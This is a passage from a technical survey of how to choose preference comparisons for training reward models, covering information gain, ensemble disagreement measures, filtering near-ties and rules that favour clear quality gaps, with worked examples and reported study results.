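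The studies were small and compared information gain only with volume removal, so they cannot show whether information gain would have beaten random selection with real people. The researchers also asked participants to rank the features by importance beforehand, to encourage consistent answers. This probably made their answers fit the choice model better than ordinary raters' answers would.

The 2020 extension also tested whether it helps to start from a demonstration, in which the person shows the robot what to do. When volume removal chose the questions, simulated raters had to answer 20 to 35 comparisons, depending on the task, to teach the program as much as one demonstration and 10 comparisons did. Bıyık and colleagues prove that under information gain, collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last, because the program can use them to choose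 better questions. They also mention later research which found that information gain questions, though easy, can make people think the robot has not learned something when it has.

### A third answer

Letting raters say "about equal" is another way to deal with options that are hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in score that a rater reliably notices. If the options have scores r₁ and r₂,

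P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + r₂ − r₁))

P(second option) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + r₁ − r₂))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(first option) × P(second option)

If δ is 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry model. If δ is 1, the value used in the experiments, a rater who sees two equally good options says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time.

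Under volume removal, identical options then no longer get the top score. They score 0.64, below the maximum of 0.67 for a question with three possible answers, because their three answers are not equally likely. That is still higher than B's score of 0.59, because raters rarely call B's options equal and its answers are therefore spread less evenly. Information gain still gives the identical pair zero, and B's value rises slightly, from 0.71 to 0.76 bits.

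The simulations fit this pattern. Allowing "about equal" as a third answer helped volume removal considerably, but learning was still faster with information gain in all four environments. Part of the benefit came from raters making fewer wrong choices, and part came from the "about equal" answers themselves, which show that two scores are close. When the researchers discarded these answers, learning slowed in three of the four environments and hardly changed in the fourth.

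Developers will not usually know a rater's threshold. In a further simulation, each rater had a different δ between 0 and 2, and the program had to learn it along with the reward function. The program learned more slowly than when it knew δ in advance, but it still did better than when raters were forced to choose. One drawback is that the program may select questions that reveal more about the rater's threshold than about the reward function.

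### What a question costs

Even an informative question may not be worth a rater's time. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each comparison's information gain, and stop when no comparison has a positive net value. The penalty can reflect how long an answer takes, how many similar questions the rater has already seen, or how hard the options are to interpret. If every question has a penalty of 0.05 bits, the program would still ask B but not D, and it would stop before showing a rater an empty comparison. Volume removal has no equally simple stopping rule, because identical options always appear to remove half the remaining volume.

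In one test, the researchers set a lower cost for pairs that differed mainly in a single feature, on the theory that people find such pairs easier to interpret. They used 100 simulated raters to choose a general cost level at which questions would stop once learning had levelled off, then tested it on 100 others. The program stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. This shows that the rule can be tuned, but not what the cost should be based on. A developer has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, and information gain counts every bit equally, even those that would not change how the system behaves.

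Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that the stopping rule is optimal. The proof compares stopping only with asking a fixed list of further questions, so it leaves out plans that depend on the answers. Suppose a rater has answered B once, which puts the odds between the two functions at 19 to 1. A second question like B is then worth 0.17 bits, so if a question must be worth at least 0.2 bits to be asked, the rule is to stop.

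But there is a 9.5% chance that the second answer would contradict the first. The odds would then be even again, and a third question would be worth 0.71 bits. A program could ask the second question, and the third only if the first two answers conflict. On average, this plan gains 0.234 bits and the penalty for asking is 0.219, so it does slightly better than stopping.

The same effect undermines a broader guarantee. The 2019 paper claimed that choosing the most informative question at each step is nearly as good as choosing the best possible sequence, but the 2020 extension withdrew the claim. Such a guarantee requires that questions never become more valuable as answers come in, and a surprising answer can make them more valuable. Information gain is still a sensible rule for choosing the next question, but there is no proof that it produces a nearly optimal sequence.

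### A calculated rater

This approach depends on the term for the rater's uncertainty, which the program calculates from a model instead of observing. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the model's accuracy limits their method. In their APReL library, the system's designer chooses the model.

An error in the model can make information gain favour the near-ties it was supposed to avoid. Suppose the model treats raters as ten times more sensitive to differences in score than they are. It would then predict that raters answer D correctly 98% of the time instead of 60%, and D's information gain would rise from 0.03 to 0.88 bits. If the model assumed that raters never make mistakes, the second term would be zero for any two options with different scores. Exact ties would still score zero, but for all other pairs information gain would be the same as uncertainty sampling, and 4.9 versus 5.1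 metres per second would again look like a perfect question.

A program can estimate a rater's sensitivity from the answers, much as it can estimate δ. But that helps only if the rest of the model is roughly right, including the assumption that all the answers reflect one reward function. This assumption is reasonable for a household robot with one owner, but less so for a language model that learns from dozens of contractors. If the contractors are split between a short poem and a long one, as in the earlier example, a program that uses information gain will come to treat the comparison as a near-tie that raters find hard, although each of them finds it easy. Bıyık notes that pairwise comparisons cannot always reveal such a mixture of preferences, and asks people to rank several options instead.

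The garbled text in comparison E is the most serious case. The model predicts that raters will answer confidently, but real raters would guess, so the true information gain is zero, not the calculated 0.71 bits. If the two functions disagreed even more strongly about the text, with each giving its preferred option a 99.3% chance, E would score 0.94 bits and rank above B.

Assuming that raters sometimes answer at random does not fix this if the assumed rate is the same for every comparison. Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, which would lower the scores of both B and E from 0.71 to 0.55 bits and leave them tied. The model needs a separate estimate for each comparison of the chance that a rater will guess. If that estimate were 90% for E, its score would drop below 0.01 bits. The comparisons that raters skipped earlier could provide evidence for these estimates.

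## The case for asking where reward models disagree

Information gain is high when plausible reward functions make confident but conflicting predictions. A developer can look for such conflicts by training several reward models on the same answers and asking about the comparisons on which their predictions differ most. Disagreement between the models suggests that the existing answers don't settle the comparison. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced this approach, called query by committee, in 1992.

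### Four measures of disagreement

Suppose that K reward models predict that the first option will win with probabilities p₁ to p_K, and that the average of these is p̄. One measure of disagreement is the variance of the predictions:

(1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)²

This measure is a close relative of the objectives in the previous section. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, splits the variance of a single answer into two parts:

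p̄(1 − p̄) = (variance of the predictions) + (average of pₖ(1 − pₖ))

The left-hand side is half the comparison's score under volume removal, and the last term is the randomness that the models predict in the rater's answer. Subtracting the last term from the left-hand side gives the variance of the predictions. Information gain is a similar difference, with entropy in place of variance. Both the variance of the predictions and information gain are zero for identical options.

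Variance and information gain can still rank questions differently. Two models that predict 0.55 and 0.45 have a slightly higher variance (0.0025) than two that predict 0.99 and 0.90 (0.0020). But the information gain is 0.007 bits in the first case and 0.032 bits in the second, because when both models consider one answer unlikely, getting that answer is strong evidence about which model is more accurate.

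Another measure is the variance of the score gaps, where each model's gap is its score for the first option minus its score for the second. Single scores would not work as well, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so two models can score a response very differently and still make the same predictions. However, score gaps have no upper limit, so they can vary widely between models even when a question has an obvious answer. If one model's gap is 4 and another's is 10, they predict that the first option will win 98% and more than 99.99% of the time, respectively. The variance of their gaps is 9, although the rater would almost certainly choose the first option, as both models predict.

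A cruder method counts votes. Each model votes for the option it scores higher, and if a share v of the models vote for the first option, the comparison's score is v(1 − v). *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses this formula for recordings of simulated robots. The formula does not account for how much higher each model scores its preferred option. With five models it can produce only three different scores, so a large pool will contain many ties.

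Vote entropy extends vote counting to more than two options. If a share vⱼ of the models vote for option j, the vote entropy is

−Σ vⱼ log vⱼ

When each comparison is a single pair, it ranks comparisons in the same order as v(1 − v). *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses it to decide which prompts need a rater. Each model votes for the best of 20 responses to a prompt, and the prompts with the most divided votes go to the rater.

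The table shows all four measures for the five comparisons from the earlier example, with the two candidate functions serving as a two-model ensemble.

| Comparison | Variance of probabilities | Variance of score gaps | Variance of votes | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: identical options | 0 | 0 | 0, if both models break ties the same way | 0 bits, on the same condition |
| B: a clear choice that separates the functions | 0.20 | 8.7 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
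| C: a clear choice with a known answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| D: a near-tie | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| E: garbled text | 0.20 | 8.7 | 0.25 | 1 bit |

The variance of the probabilities and the variance of the score gaps both rank B far above D. The variance of the votes gives D the maximum score of 0.25, the same as B, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each model's prediction falls. It can therefore make a comparison between near-identical responses look valuable. If two responses differ only by a comma and the models predict 0.501 and 0.499, the variance of the probabilities is 0.000001, but the variance of the votes is still 0.25.

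If two options are equally good, the models' votes will stay divided however many answers are collected. Each model's prediction will end up slightly above or below 0.5 by chance, even as the variance of the predicted probabilities shrinks towards zero. Vote entropy has the same problem when it is used to choose prompts. If the two best responses to a prompt are near-copies, the votes may split between them, and the prompt will appear to need a rater.

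All four measures give E the same score as B, because none of them uses any information about the rater.

### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for asking where reward models disagree. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemma, a nine-billion-parameter language model, on answers from a simulated rater. For each prompt, the current version of Gemma generated 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the winner of every pair, and the rater judged the pair whose 100 predicted probabilities had the highest variance. The researchers updated both the reward model and Gemma after every 64 answers.

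The 100 networks all use the same features, which a single large language model extracts from each response. Together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Networks that share so much could easily end up making the same predictions. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues paired each one with a second network whose random weights never change, and added the two outputs. Where there are answers to learn from, training can compensate for the random part. Elsewhere the random parts remain, so the predictions still differ.

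With fewer than 20,000 answers, this method performed as well as ordinary offline RLHF did with 200,000. The researchers measured performance by how often the simulated rater preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. They say earlier work on choosing informative comparisons for language models had reported savings of two to five times. They also project that their method would perform as well with a million answers as offline RLHF would with a billion, but this extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tested.

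Only part of the tenfold saving comes from choosing better comparisons. The offline method collects all its answers about responses from the original model before training starts. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that retrains and generates new responses after every 25,600 answers, and an online version that updates both models after every 64 answers but picks a random pair from the 16 responses. Both did much better than the offline method.

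The online version is the right benchmark for the selection rule because it is otherwise nearly identical to the full method. The full method scores responses with a slightly more complex network, but the researchers found that this network did not help the other versions. The full method still outperformed the online version, and they conclude that online training and selection each bring very large gains. However, they show the four versions' results only as curves and do not say how many labels the online version needs to match the offline one, so we cannot tell how much of the tenfold reduction in labels comes from each.

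The offline baseline also had other disadvantages. Earlier online methods tend to collapse as training continues, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. Their online versions also train Gemma on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, while the offline version uses random pairs. A developer who already trains online should expect less than a tenfold saving from the selection rule.

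By preferring pairs with high variance, the rule avoids comparisons between responses that say almost the same thing. In one example, the task was to classify a remark about the water in fruit and vegetables as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." In a reading comprehension task, the lowest-variance pair was two sentences with almost the same wording, and the highest-variance pair gave different explanations for the same conclusion.

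But the researchers produced these examples with the untrained ensemble. Its networks had not yet been fitted to any preferences, so their predictions differed most when two responses had very different features. Garbled text can also have unusual features. The experiment could not measure the harm from selecting such text, because the simulated rater, a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, gives a score to any text. The rater's choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model, which matches the ensemble's assumption.

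### Earlier results

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement in 2017. They sampled many pairs of clips and sent the rater those on which the ensemble's predictions had the highest variance. They called this a "crude approximation" and wrote that, ideally, a program would choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer. They found that the method made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarise the 2017 results as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks.

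Shin and colleagues compared vote counting with information gain, and ensembles with dropout, which needs less computation because it approximates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of a single network. Vote counting with an ensemble gave the best results overall, even though vote counting cannot distinguish B from D. One possible explanation is that their questions came from randomly chosen segments of recorded movement, which are rarely near-copies of each other. Two responses from the same language model to the same prompt are much more likely to be near-copies.

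Gleave and Irving tried the approach on a language model, the first such attempt that they knew of. They used a dataset of about 93,000 already answered comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used each selection rule to choose 4,096 of these answers to reveal. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one the rule scored highest. The researchers tested the variance of predicted probabilities, uncertainty sampling, and a form of Thompson sampling, which picks one model from the ensemble at random and follows its preferences. None of the three produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. The same was true with 1,024 answers, and when they tested the reward models on summaries of news articles.

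The selection rules could have failed because the comparisons were all about equally useful, or because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as a simulated rater. This gave them the exact probability of each answer, so they could measure the error in the ensemble's predictions without noise from random answers. If disagreement is a good indicator of what the ensemble hasn't learned, it should be highest where the predictions are least accurate.

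Disagreement between the models was only weakly correlated with their error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three models and peaked at 0.36 with 42, which explains only about 13% of the variation. The ensemble's average prediction was nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that options it gave a 70% chance won about 70% of the time. The ensemble could therefore estimate how uncertain an answer was, but it was poor at estimating how much of that uncertainty came from what the models had not learned.

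Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar. All started from the same pretrained language model, and differed at first only in a randomly initialised final layer and in which answers they saw. Models with a common origin can make the same mistake. When they do, they disagree little, so the program does not select the question that would correct them. Gleave and Irving suggested training several language models from scratch, or using thousands of ensemble members.

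Asghari and colleagues' better results may be partly due to the fixed random networks, which address this problem directly. But the two studies differ in many other ways. Gleave and Irving used human answers about existing pairs and measured the reward model's accuracy, while Asghari and colleagues used simulated answers about new responses and measured the language model's quality. Gleave and Irving also cautioned that a fixed set of pairs might make active selection look less useful than it is.

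### Too many versions of one question

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found that repetitive selections were another reason for the failure. They used the same human answers about Reddit summaries and calculated information gain from an ensemble. Their program picked 320 comparisons at a time. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times in the first batch.

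The usual problem with choosing a batch at once is that it can include several comparisons of summaries of the same post. If the models disagree about one pair of summaries of a post, they are likely to disagree about the others too. The dataset has about 14,000 distinct posts for some 92,000 comparisons, so a typical post appears in six or seven.

Melo and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective, which favours prompts unlike those already chosen:

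(information gain) + β × (entropy of the chosen prompts)

Here entropy measures how widely the chosen prompts are spread in the language model's internal representation, and β sets how much weight this gets. The program can update the second term after every choice because this needs no answers. Once it has picked a post, similar posts score lower for the rest of the batch.

With this change, the reward model needed 33% fewer answers than with random selection to predict people's choices equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which it had not seen in training. Information gain alone was no better than random selection on the Reddit posts, although it did help on the news articles. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same when the researchers replaced their seven-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Information gain alone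 still did not help with these larger models, so its original failure was not just a result of using a small model.

Melo and colleagues also tested whether the kind of uncertainty used to select comparisons matters. They kept the diversity term but replaced information gain with total uncertainty, which uncertainty sampling uses, and the results were substantially worse. This is good evidence that disagreement can partly separate ignorance from noise, because the answers came from people and nothing else in the objective changed. An ensemble can evidently be useful even when its disagreement is only weakly related to its errors, provided that the program does not concentrate a batch on a few posts.

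Melo and colleagues warn that the diversity term could also give nonsensical prompts high scores if they are scattered across the representation, since each one would look new. They compare this to the "noisy TV" problem, in which a program that seeks novelty gets stuck watching random static. Their pool contained human-written posts, which limits the danger. In a pool of machine-written prompts, adding the diversity term could favour garbled text even more than selecting by disagreement alone does.

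### How good the estimates are now

More recent ways of estimating uncertainty have not settled the matter. *RewardUQ* compares four of them:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a shared language model;
- an ensemble of eight sets of small adjustments spread through the layers of the language model;
- dropout, applied to a model trained with DPO;
- a single layer of weights with a statistical estimate of how uncertain they are.

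The study evaluates each method by whether its predictions are confident when right and uncertain when wrong. A prediction counts as confident if the plausible ranges for the two responses' scores do not overlap.

No method was consistently best. The size of the language model and its previous training mattered more than the choice of method. The methods that leave the language model unchanged worked much better when it had already learned to score responses from about 26 million comparisons than when it was a general-purpose model. Most earlier work on reward model uncertainty started from general-purpose models, so it may have underestimated these methods. But they save little labelling if a developer must first collect 26 million comparisons to choose the next few thousand well, rather than use a suitable model someone else has already trained. Returns also diminished as models got larger,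 which the study attributes to overconfidence.

The study does not test whether better estimates lead to better questions. It also makes the usual assumption that there is one true reward function and that all randomness comes from the rater's choice. Under this assumption, a comparison that raters disagree about looks the same as a near-tie. If the raters are evenly divided, the models will all learn to predict 0.5 and will stop disagreeing, even though the raters still disagree.

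### Filtering out near-ties

AERO, the method of Singhal and colleagues, combines disagreement with a separate test for noise. It first uses vote entropy to divide each batch of 128 prompts into high-disagreement and low-disagreement groups. A simulated rater answers one comparison for each prompt in the high-disagreement group. For each prompt in the low-disagreement group, the ensemble selects the pair of responses on which its average prediction is most confident and supplies the answer itself. The language model learns from both kinds of answer, but the ensemble learns only from the rater's.

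For each prompt that goes to the rater, the program uses Thompson sampling again to choose the first option: it picks one of the 20 reward models at random and takes the response that model scores highest. The second option is the response whose score gap with the first varies most across the ensemble. The next section covers the results of Thompson sampling on the UltraFeedback prompts.

Before making this choice, the program filters out pairs that look like near-ties. It calculates the entropy of each model's prediction and takes the average:

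(1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

This is the rater's expected uncertainty from the previous section, except that Singhal and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the maximum is 0.693 instead of 1. They discard every pair with an average above 0.6. A single prediction's uncertainty exceeds that limit if the prediction lies between about 0.29 and 0.71.

A scores 0.69 and D scores 0.67, so the filter discards both. B, C and E each score 0.20, so it keeps them. The variance of the score gaps then rules out C, which leaves B and E tied for first. The filter cannot remove garbled text like E because it discards only comparisons where the models predict a toss-up, and in E each model makes a confident prediction.

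The filter also discards the comparisons that Zhao and Jun's greedy rule is designed to find. If the ensemble had learned the true probabilities in their artificial data, the filter would discard all the hard comparisons and many of the easy ones. When the true probability is 71%, two raters agree only 59% of the time. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement in human preference data at 60–75%, so at the lower end the filter might remove a large part of the dataset.

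In Singhal and colleagues' tests, the full method needed 30–40% fewer answers from the rater than SEA, the most similar earlier method, and did about as well or better on a benchmark that used a different AI judge. Most of this benefit came from the choice of prompts. When the researchers picked the same share of prompts for the rater at random, the results were worse at every budget they compared. Removing the filter made little difference. The versions with and without it performed similarly for most of the training, though the one with the filter had a small lead in the second half and trained on about 5.5% fewer comparisons.

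Reducing the number of answers needed from raters in this way takes more computing. Over three training runs, AERO generated ten times as many responses as a simple online method that compares two random responses to each prompt. It used about 160 GPU hours, against 67 for the simple method. The extra computing is worthwhile if the rater is an expensive specialist, but less so if the rater is another AI model.

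The experiment also shows how often an ensemble can agree and be wrong. In a separate, shorter run, Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the ensemble's own answers against the simulated rater, which agreed with only 76.4% of them. The rater always prefers the response it scores higher, so randomness in its answers cannot explain the mismatches. The ensemble was wrong about nearly a quarter of these pairs, even though they came from low-disagreement prompts and were the ones it was most confident about.

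The filter has the opposite problem, because it can discard comparisons as noisy when the model just hasn't learned to predict them yet. An untrained model may predict something close to 0.5 for every comparison. Singhal and colleagues therefore leave the filter off until the ensemble has learned from about 1,000 answers. It discards many comparisons at first, but only five to ten per round by about the thirtieth round of training. More data would not remove true randomness in the answers, so part of the decline probably reflects the models learning to answer questions that the filter had classed as ambiguous. Part may also come from the language model producing responses that are easier to tell apart.

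The simulated rater never answered at random, so even the closest comparison had a reliable answer and the filter had no noise to remove. The small benefit in these tests is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would perform with people, whose answers to near-ties are close to random. The filter could save much more of their time, or it could discard the close comparisons that a developer needs for ranking good responses.

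## The case for asking about clear differences

Most of the acquisition objectives covered so far favour comparisons whose answers are in doubt. A rival view is that training works better when one response is clearly better than the other, because raters rarely get such comparisons wrong. If they pick the better response 95% of the time, five answers in every 100 train the model to prefer the worse response, compared with 45 in a near-tie that splits raters 55 to 45.

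### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make the boldest version of this case in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They consider pairs in which even the better response is no better than what a model can already write. Training the model to imitate that response would not help and might make the model worse. They hypothesize that training the model to prefer it to the worse response can still improve the model beyond the quality of either response, because the model learns from the difference in quality, or delta.

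A toy experiment measured quality by the number of bold headings in a response. A Llama model with three billion parameters used 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1. The pairs taught the model whether to use more or fewer headings, but not how many to use.

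The main experiment used Tülu 3, an open model. Its makers had built its preference data from the responses of large models and used GPT-4o as the judge. The judging alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used no judge, instead taking responses from two small Qwen models and always labelling the larger model's response as the better one. The starting model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training on the Qwen data raised this to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

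Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, the 72-billion-parameter model over the 32- and 14-billion ones, made the trained model worse than before training. Both responses in these pairs were much better than the trained model's own, and the researchers suspect that DPO taught it to avoid good responses.

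They also prove a version of the hypothesis for simple classifiers. Each classifier is a direction in space, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. Two teachers label every example, and a student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label. Where the teachers agree, the updates cancel. On average, the student moves along

(stronger teacher's direction) − (weaker teacher's direction)

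The stronger teacher points closer to the truth, so the difference between the two teachers points partly towards the truth even if both are worse than the student. The rest of the difference is noise, which does the most harm when it lines up with errors the student already makes. Random errors rarely line up in high dimensions. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Real language models learn from similar text, so their errors may line up more often.

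*Olmo 3* (2025) describes applying the idea to a released model. Imitating responses from a Qwen model had begun to make Olmo worse, but training Olmo to prefer those responses to much weaker ones still helped.

### Two rules that look for large gaps

Pairing a large model with a small one fixes every comparison in advance. Melikidze and colleagues turned the idea into two acquisition objectives. In their ActiveUltraFeedback pipeline, 30 language models each respond to every prompt. An ensemble of 20 small reward models gives each response an average score and a standard deviation, which the pipeline uses to set a range of plausible scores.

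Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) works as follows:

1. Draw a random score for each response from its range, and take the response with the highest draw.
2. Draw new scores, and take the response with the lowest draw.
3. If both steps give the same response, repeat the second step. After a set number of failures, choose the second response at random.

For each pair, DeltaUCB subtracts the bottom of one response's range from the top of the other's, then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the result into a probability of winning. It picks the pair with the highest probability, without any random draws. This pair is usually the response whose range has the highest top and the one whose range has the lowest bottom.

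Melikidze and colleagues compared these rules with several others. Double Thompson sampling is like DRTS, except that it takes the highest draw both times. InfoMax picks the pair with the largest difference between the best-case and worst-case probability that one response wins. The rules can select quite different pairs, as a made-up example with four responses shows.

| Response | Estimated score | Range |
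|---|---|---|
| W | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| X | 2.8 | 2.2 to 3.4 |
| Y | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| Z | −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

- Double Thompson sampling compares W with X, because Y and Z can never get the highest draw.
- DeltaUCB compares W with Y, since W would win 99.6% of the time in the best case.
- DRTS compares W or X with Z three quarters of the time, and with Y otherwise.
- InfoMax compares Y with Z, because Y's chance of winning could be anywhere from 18% to 97%.

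InfoMax would give an even higher score to two copies of Y. The calculation allows one copy to score 2 while the other scores −2, so the chance that the first wins seems to range from 2% to 98%, when it is exactly 50%. The published algorithms never pair a response with itself, but two models can write the same short answer. Measuring disagreement about the score gap, as in the previous section, avoids this error because each reward model gives both copies the same score.

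DeltaUCB has a milder form of the problem. It would choose two copies of a response only if that response's range were wide enough to outweigh the gaps between the others. Garbled text might have such a range, but DRTS and DeltaUCB would more often pair it with a good response, and a rater can easily judge that pair.

### Results with 30 models and an AI judge

The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts, with one comparison for each. The simulated rater was a Qwen language model with 235 billion parameters. It scored responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won.

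Melikidze and colleagues trained two copies of the same eight-billion-parameter model that Geng and colleagues had used on each set of answers. They trained one copy with DPO and tested it on four "downstream" benchmarks of maths, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. They trained the other as a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Before training, the model scored 0.506 downstream and 0.290 on RewardBench 2, out of a maximum of 1.

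| Selection method | Downstream gain | RewardBench 2 gain | Preferred response's average score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as judged | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
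| Large Qwen model over small one, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.5 | 1.6 |

The researchers count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 downstream or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. Downstream, DRTS beat random selection by ten times that threshold. InfoMax and double Thompson sampling both did significantly worse than random selection, and did not differ significantly from each other. On RewardBench 2, DRTS scored 0.034 above random selection and double Thompson sampling scored 0.054 below random selection. InfoMax's lead of 0.019 over random selection falls just short of significance, as does DRTS's lead of 0.015 over InfoMax.

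The evidence for an advantage on RewardBench 2 is weaker than it first appears. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, DRTS gained 0.277 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.025, and DeltaUCB gained 0.282, both about the same as the 0.278 for random selection. The higher figures in the table are each ensemble-based rule's best result from 12 settings, selected on the same benchmark, whereas random selection has no such settings to tune. If 12 equally good settings varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.025, the best would score about 0.04 above the average.

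The downstream advantage is much more robust. Over the five seeds, DRTS gained 0.114 and DeltaUCB 0.101, both still more than twice the gain from random selection. The chat benchmark accounts for about half of DRTS's total gain, but without it DRTS would still gain 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random selection. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB also outperformed models trained on 60,000 random ones.

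### Why looking for the best response produces near-ties

Double Thompson sampling comes from research on "dueling bandits", which studies how to find the best option through comparisons without showing people too many poor ones. A comparison's regret is how far its options fall short of the best one available. Regret is zero only if both options are the best, so the ideal question by this measure compares the best response with itself.

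As the ensemble learns which responses are strong, the same few tend to win both draws. The algorithm redraws until it has two different responses, so it ends up comparing the favourite with one that is nearly as strong. This makes sense for a service whose users have to read both responses, but a paid rater loses nothing by reading a bad one. The preferred responses scored 4.86 on average and the rejected ones 4.58, so the DPO-trained model learned to avoid responses that were nearly as good.

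InfoMax went wrong in a different way. Recent large models scored near the maximum so consistently that the ensemble was confident about them. Small, older models were erratic, so InfoMax kept choosing their responses. Its preferred responses were the weakest of any method's, and only slightly better than the rejected ones.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that the quality of the preferred response matters most. The results for double Thompson sampling are evidence against a simple version of this view, because it found slightly better preferred responses than DRTS but produced less than a fifth of the downstream gain. The paper does accept that some contrast is necessary, and predicts that making the rejected response even worse soon stops helping. The results in the table fit that prediction, because choosing the best and worst of all 30 responses widened the gap further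 but brought no extra downstream gain.

A clear-difference rule also needs a pool that contains clear differences. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to the 15 largest models, DRTS's downstream gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090.

The training method matters too. The researchers repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. DRTS's lead over random selection shrank from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. SimPO's results varied by about 0.015 between seeds. Random selection with SimPO gained 0.166, more than DRTS did with DPO. Much of the benefit of choosing clear differences may therefore be specific to DPO.

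### Moderate gaps and varied content

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) take a middle position in *Active Reward Modeling*, the published version of *Reviving The Classics*. They argue that the options in a good comparison should differ moderately in score and that the comparisons should cover varied content. Their objective is the D-optimal design described earlier, applied to the features in the reward model's last layer. It chooses the batch of comparisons that maximises

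det( Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ )

where x lists the differences between the two responses' features and p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. For a pair with a p of 99% to count as much as a toss-up, its squared feature differences have to be 25 times as large. The determinant rewards variety, because it is close to zero if all the comparisons vary the features in the same way.

Shen and colleagues tested Maxdiff, among other rules, against this objective. Maxdiff picks the pairs with the largest predicted score gaps. In a two-dimensional test problem, it kept comparing a few extreme points with many others. D-optimal design beat Maxdiff and other methods in the language model tests described earlier. Its results also varied less between runs, and it worked best in small batches, with the reward model retrained after each one.

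This is consistent with the success of DRTS, which was mainly in downstream scores. On RewardBench 2, gap size made little difference over a wide range. InfoMax's average gap was 0.5 and the best-and-worst method's was 3.3, but their gains differed by only 0.021. Melikidze and colleagues also suggest that reward models benefit more from diversity than from large gaps. A later section discusses why reward model scores and downstream scores can diverge.

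### Whether obvious pairs teach anything

The main objection to asking about clear differences is that an answer everyone can predict carries no information. Comparison C from the earlier example has zero information gain for this reason. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) makes the same point about training updates. If a model already scores the better response 4 points higher, the expected answer produces only 1.8% of the largest possible correction.

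The objection applies only if the model being trained already predicts the judge's choice. DPO's scores measure change since training began, so the model starts by treating both responses in every pair as equally likely to be preferred, even when the choice is obvious to a judge. The objection applies more to Maxdiff, which selects pairs using the same reward model that will learn from them and so favours pairs where that model already predicts the choice.

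*Less is More* (2025) found that the gap a separate reward model assigns to a pair correlates only weakly with the gap assigned by the model in training. Huang, Wu and colleagues use both gaps in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025). They select pairs where the gap from the model in training falls furthest short of the target, and report better results than with either gap alone.

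Always preferring a large Qwen model to a small one produced a gain of only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, which seems to be the best support for the objection. But the size of the gap cannot explain this result, because the average gap was 1.6, smaller than for DRTS or DeltaUCB, which did far better. A more likely cause is that the same two models wrote every pair.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) explain how this can mislead a model in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Suppose a feature unrelated to quality, such as bold text, appears in a share a of the preferred responses and a share b of the rejected ones. Someone who guessed the label from that feature alone would be right with probability

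½ + ½|a − b|

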